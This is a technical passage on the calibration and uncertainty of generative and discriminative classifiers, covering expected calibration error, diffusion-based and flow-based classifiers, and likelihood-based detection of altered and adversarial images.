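$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\left|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\right|$$

If 600 of 1,000 predictions have 95% confidence but only 90% accuracy, and the other 400 are perfectly calibrated, the ECE is 0.03. *V-ECE* (2026) reports that the result depends on the number of bins and tends to be too high. A low ECE also isn't enough to make confidence useful. A classifier that gave every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy, would have an ECE of zero, but its confidence would never distinguish a safe answer from a doubtful one.

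For text, Kasa, Gupta and colleagues measured calibration in their comparison of transformers trained from scratch. On film reviews with five grades, the discriminative encoder was well calibrated with any amount of training data, while the masked language model matched it only when data was plentiful. With few examples, the autoregressive classifier that puts the label first, and so models $p(x \mid y)$, was better calibrated than the version that puts it last on seven of nine datasets. Larger models were no better calibrated than smaller ones, and sometimes worse.

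In *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers*, Kumar (2026) asks a text diffusion model whether a document expresses a given label and compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no". This is a discriminative use of the model. Kumar notes that the raw log-odds are not calibrated probabilities, and uses 200 labelled examples to choose a temperature and thresholds. The log-odds also depend heavily on the prompt's layout. When one prompt asked about all the labels at once, the alphabetically first label got a "yes" for 99.4% of the texts in one dataset and for all of them in another.

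For images, *Conditional Diffusion Models are Medical Image Classifiers* (Favero, Saremi and colleagues, 2025) measures confidence by voting instead of using a softmax. Each of 501 noise draws counts as a vote for the class with the lower error, and a close vote marks the prediction as uncertain. With a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, accuracy was 94.8% on skin lesions and 85.0% on chest X-rays. Discarding the most uncertain 45% of cases raised it to 100% and 95%. In the skin test set of about 1,020 images, all of the roughly 50 mistakes were therefore among the discarded cases.

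This is good evidence that close votes signal likely mistakes. But Favero and colleagues don't report a calibration error, and a vote share isn't a probability of being right. In the invented example of the two dog breeds, one breed had a very slightly lower error on every draw, so the vote would be unanimous even if a systematic error in the network caused the difference.

The softmax outputs of ordinary discriminative classifiers aren't reliably calibrated either. In *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026), two networks that classify brain scans were slightly underconfident, and scaling with a single temperature cut their ECE from about 0.07 to 0.02. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) reports calibration errors of 18% to 26% on skin lesions for methods that treat one label per image as certain when the true label is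 ambiguous. A temperature fitted on familiar data may also fail on unfamiliar data. In *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, two text encoders still had an ECE of 0.120 and 0.101 on text from other domains. Discriminative training does have the advantage of acting directly on $p(y \mid x)$, which accounts for only a small part of the log-likelihood that generative training targets.

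### Trading likelihood for class information

If likelihood training neglects the label, one can give the label more weight. Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*, did this on ImageNet with a flow that maps every image to a point $z$ and gives each class a Gaussian with its own centre $\mu_y$. All the classes share one map, so the change in volume cancels exactly when the classifier compares labels. For equally common classes, the log-odds depend only on distances:

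$$\log \frac{p(y_1 \mid x)}{p(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\|z - \mu_2\|^2 - \|z - \mu_1\|^2}{2}$$

The training loss is $\mathcal{L}_X + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_Y$. The first term falls as the model of $p(x)$ improves, the second falls as the posterior for the right label rises, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. *Training Normalizing Flows with the Information Bottleneck for Competitive Generative Classification* (2020) had already used this kind of loss on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

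To measure calibration, Mackowiak and colleagues looked at predictions with at least 99.7% confidence. No more than 0.3% of these should be wrong, and the overconfidence error is the actual share of mistakes divided by 0.3%. They also tested whether a two-sided likelihood test could detect ImageNet photographs altered in 15 ways, such as by noise, blur or fog:

| $\beta$ | Bits per dimension | Accuracy (%) | Overconfidence error | AUROC, altered images |
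|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (density only) | 2.59 | – | – | 0.775 |
| 1 | 4.34 | 67.3 | 3.87 | 0.679 |
| 2 | 6.14 | 71.7 | 4.13 | 0.736 |
| 8 | 12.35 | 74.6 | 4.73 | 0.659 |
| 16 | 17.43 | 75.5 | 4.15 | 0.624 |
| ∞ (labels only) | 47.01 | 76.3 | 5.12 | 0.442 |
| ResNet-50 | – | 77.4 | 6.75 | – |

Moving from $\beta = 0$ to $\beta = 1$ helps the model learn the class label, which carries only 10 bits of information, but adds 1.75 bits per dimension, or about 263,000 bits for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Accuracy is still ten points below the ResNet's.

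The flow with $\beta = 1$ is less overconfident than the ResNet. Among each model's most confident predictions, about 1.2% of the flow's are wrong, compared with about 2.0% of the ResNet's. The flow's error rate is still nearly four times what it should be, since its confidence implies at most 0.3%. More than half of the improvement over the ResNet is also present at $\beta = \infty$, where training ignores the density, so that part can't come from generative training. Mackowiak and colleagues suggest that it comes from the arrangement of the Gaussians, because similar classes overlap, which makes the model uncertain between them. Another possible reason is label smoothing, which discourages extreme confidence. They used it to train the flows but don't mention it for the ResNet.

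Their ECE, in contrast, was between 0.16% and 0.17% for every model. They computed it over the probabilities of all 1,000 classes, and for a typical image about 990 of those are correctly close to zero. Including these easy cases hides any miscalibration in the other ten or so.

The flow can also show whether a prediction is uncertain because two classes fit, with $z$ in the overlap between their Gaussians, or because none does, with $z$ far from every centre. A discriminative posterior could be 50% in either case. The log-posterior also splits into a sum over a 7 by 7 grid of image regions, which gives a heatmap for each class. In one photograph of a bird, the head supported "limpkin" while the feathers looked more like those of an eagle or vulture. The heatmap breaks down the model's actual output and is not a separate estimate, although its contrast depends on how one divides the shared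 denominator between the regions.

Rejecting odd inputs worked for some alterations and failed for others. With $\beta = 2$, which Mackowiak and colleagues consider the best compromise, the AUROC was 0.965 for fog and 0.948 for Gaussian noise, but 0.309 for snow and 0.441 for changes in brightness. The flow also made more mistakes than the ResNet on altered images, but its uncertainty on them increased more, as a trustworthy classifier's should.

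### Does $p(x)$ add a warning when the posterior is sure?

The marginal likelihood can help identify strange inputs, but not ambiguous ones. In the example of the two Gaussians with means of −1 and +1, the posterior was nearly certain at $x = 10$, and only the tiny marginal density indicated a problem. But most mistakes happen near $x = 0$, where the classes overlap. The density there is 0.242, slightly higher than the 0.226 at $x = 1$, the centre of a class.

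In *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models*, Shao, Song and Ermon (2020) trained a PixelCNN on CIFAR-100 and compared its likelihoods for test images that a discriminative classifier got right and wrong. The two distributions were almost indistinguishable, so the pixel likelihood $p(x)$ gave practically no warning of ordinary mistakes.

A density model of the classifier's own features did better. Shao and colleagues fitted a mixture of 100 Gaussians to these features, and low density predicted mistakes about as well as temperature-scaled confidence for one of two networks but not the other. The features contain information the classifier has extracted from an image, which a density model of pixels lacks.

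The feature density was most useful on adversarial examples, where the classifier's confidence was not a reliable warning. It separated them from ordinary images with an AUROC between 0.76 and 1.00, depending on the attack and the network. Those attacks were designed only to fool the classifier. When Fetaya and colleagues designed an attack on their CIFAR-10 flow to evade the likelihood threshold as well, it succeeded on every image.
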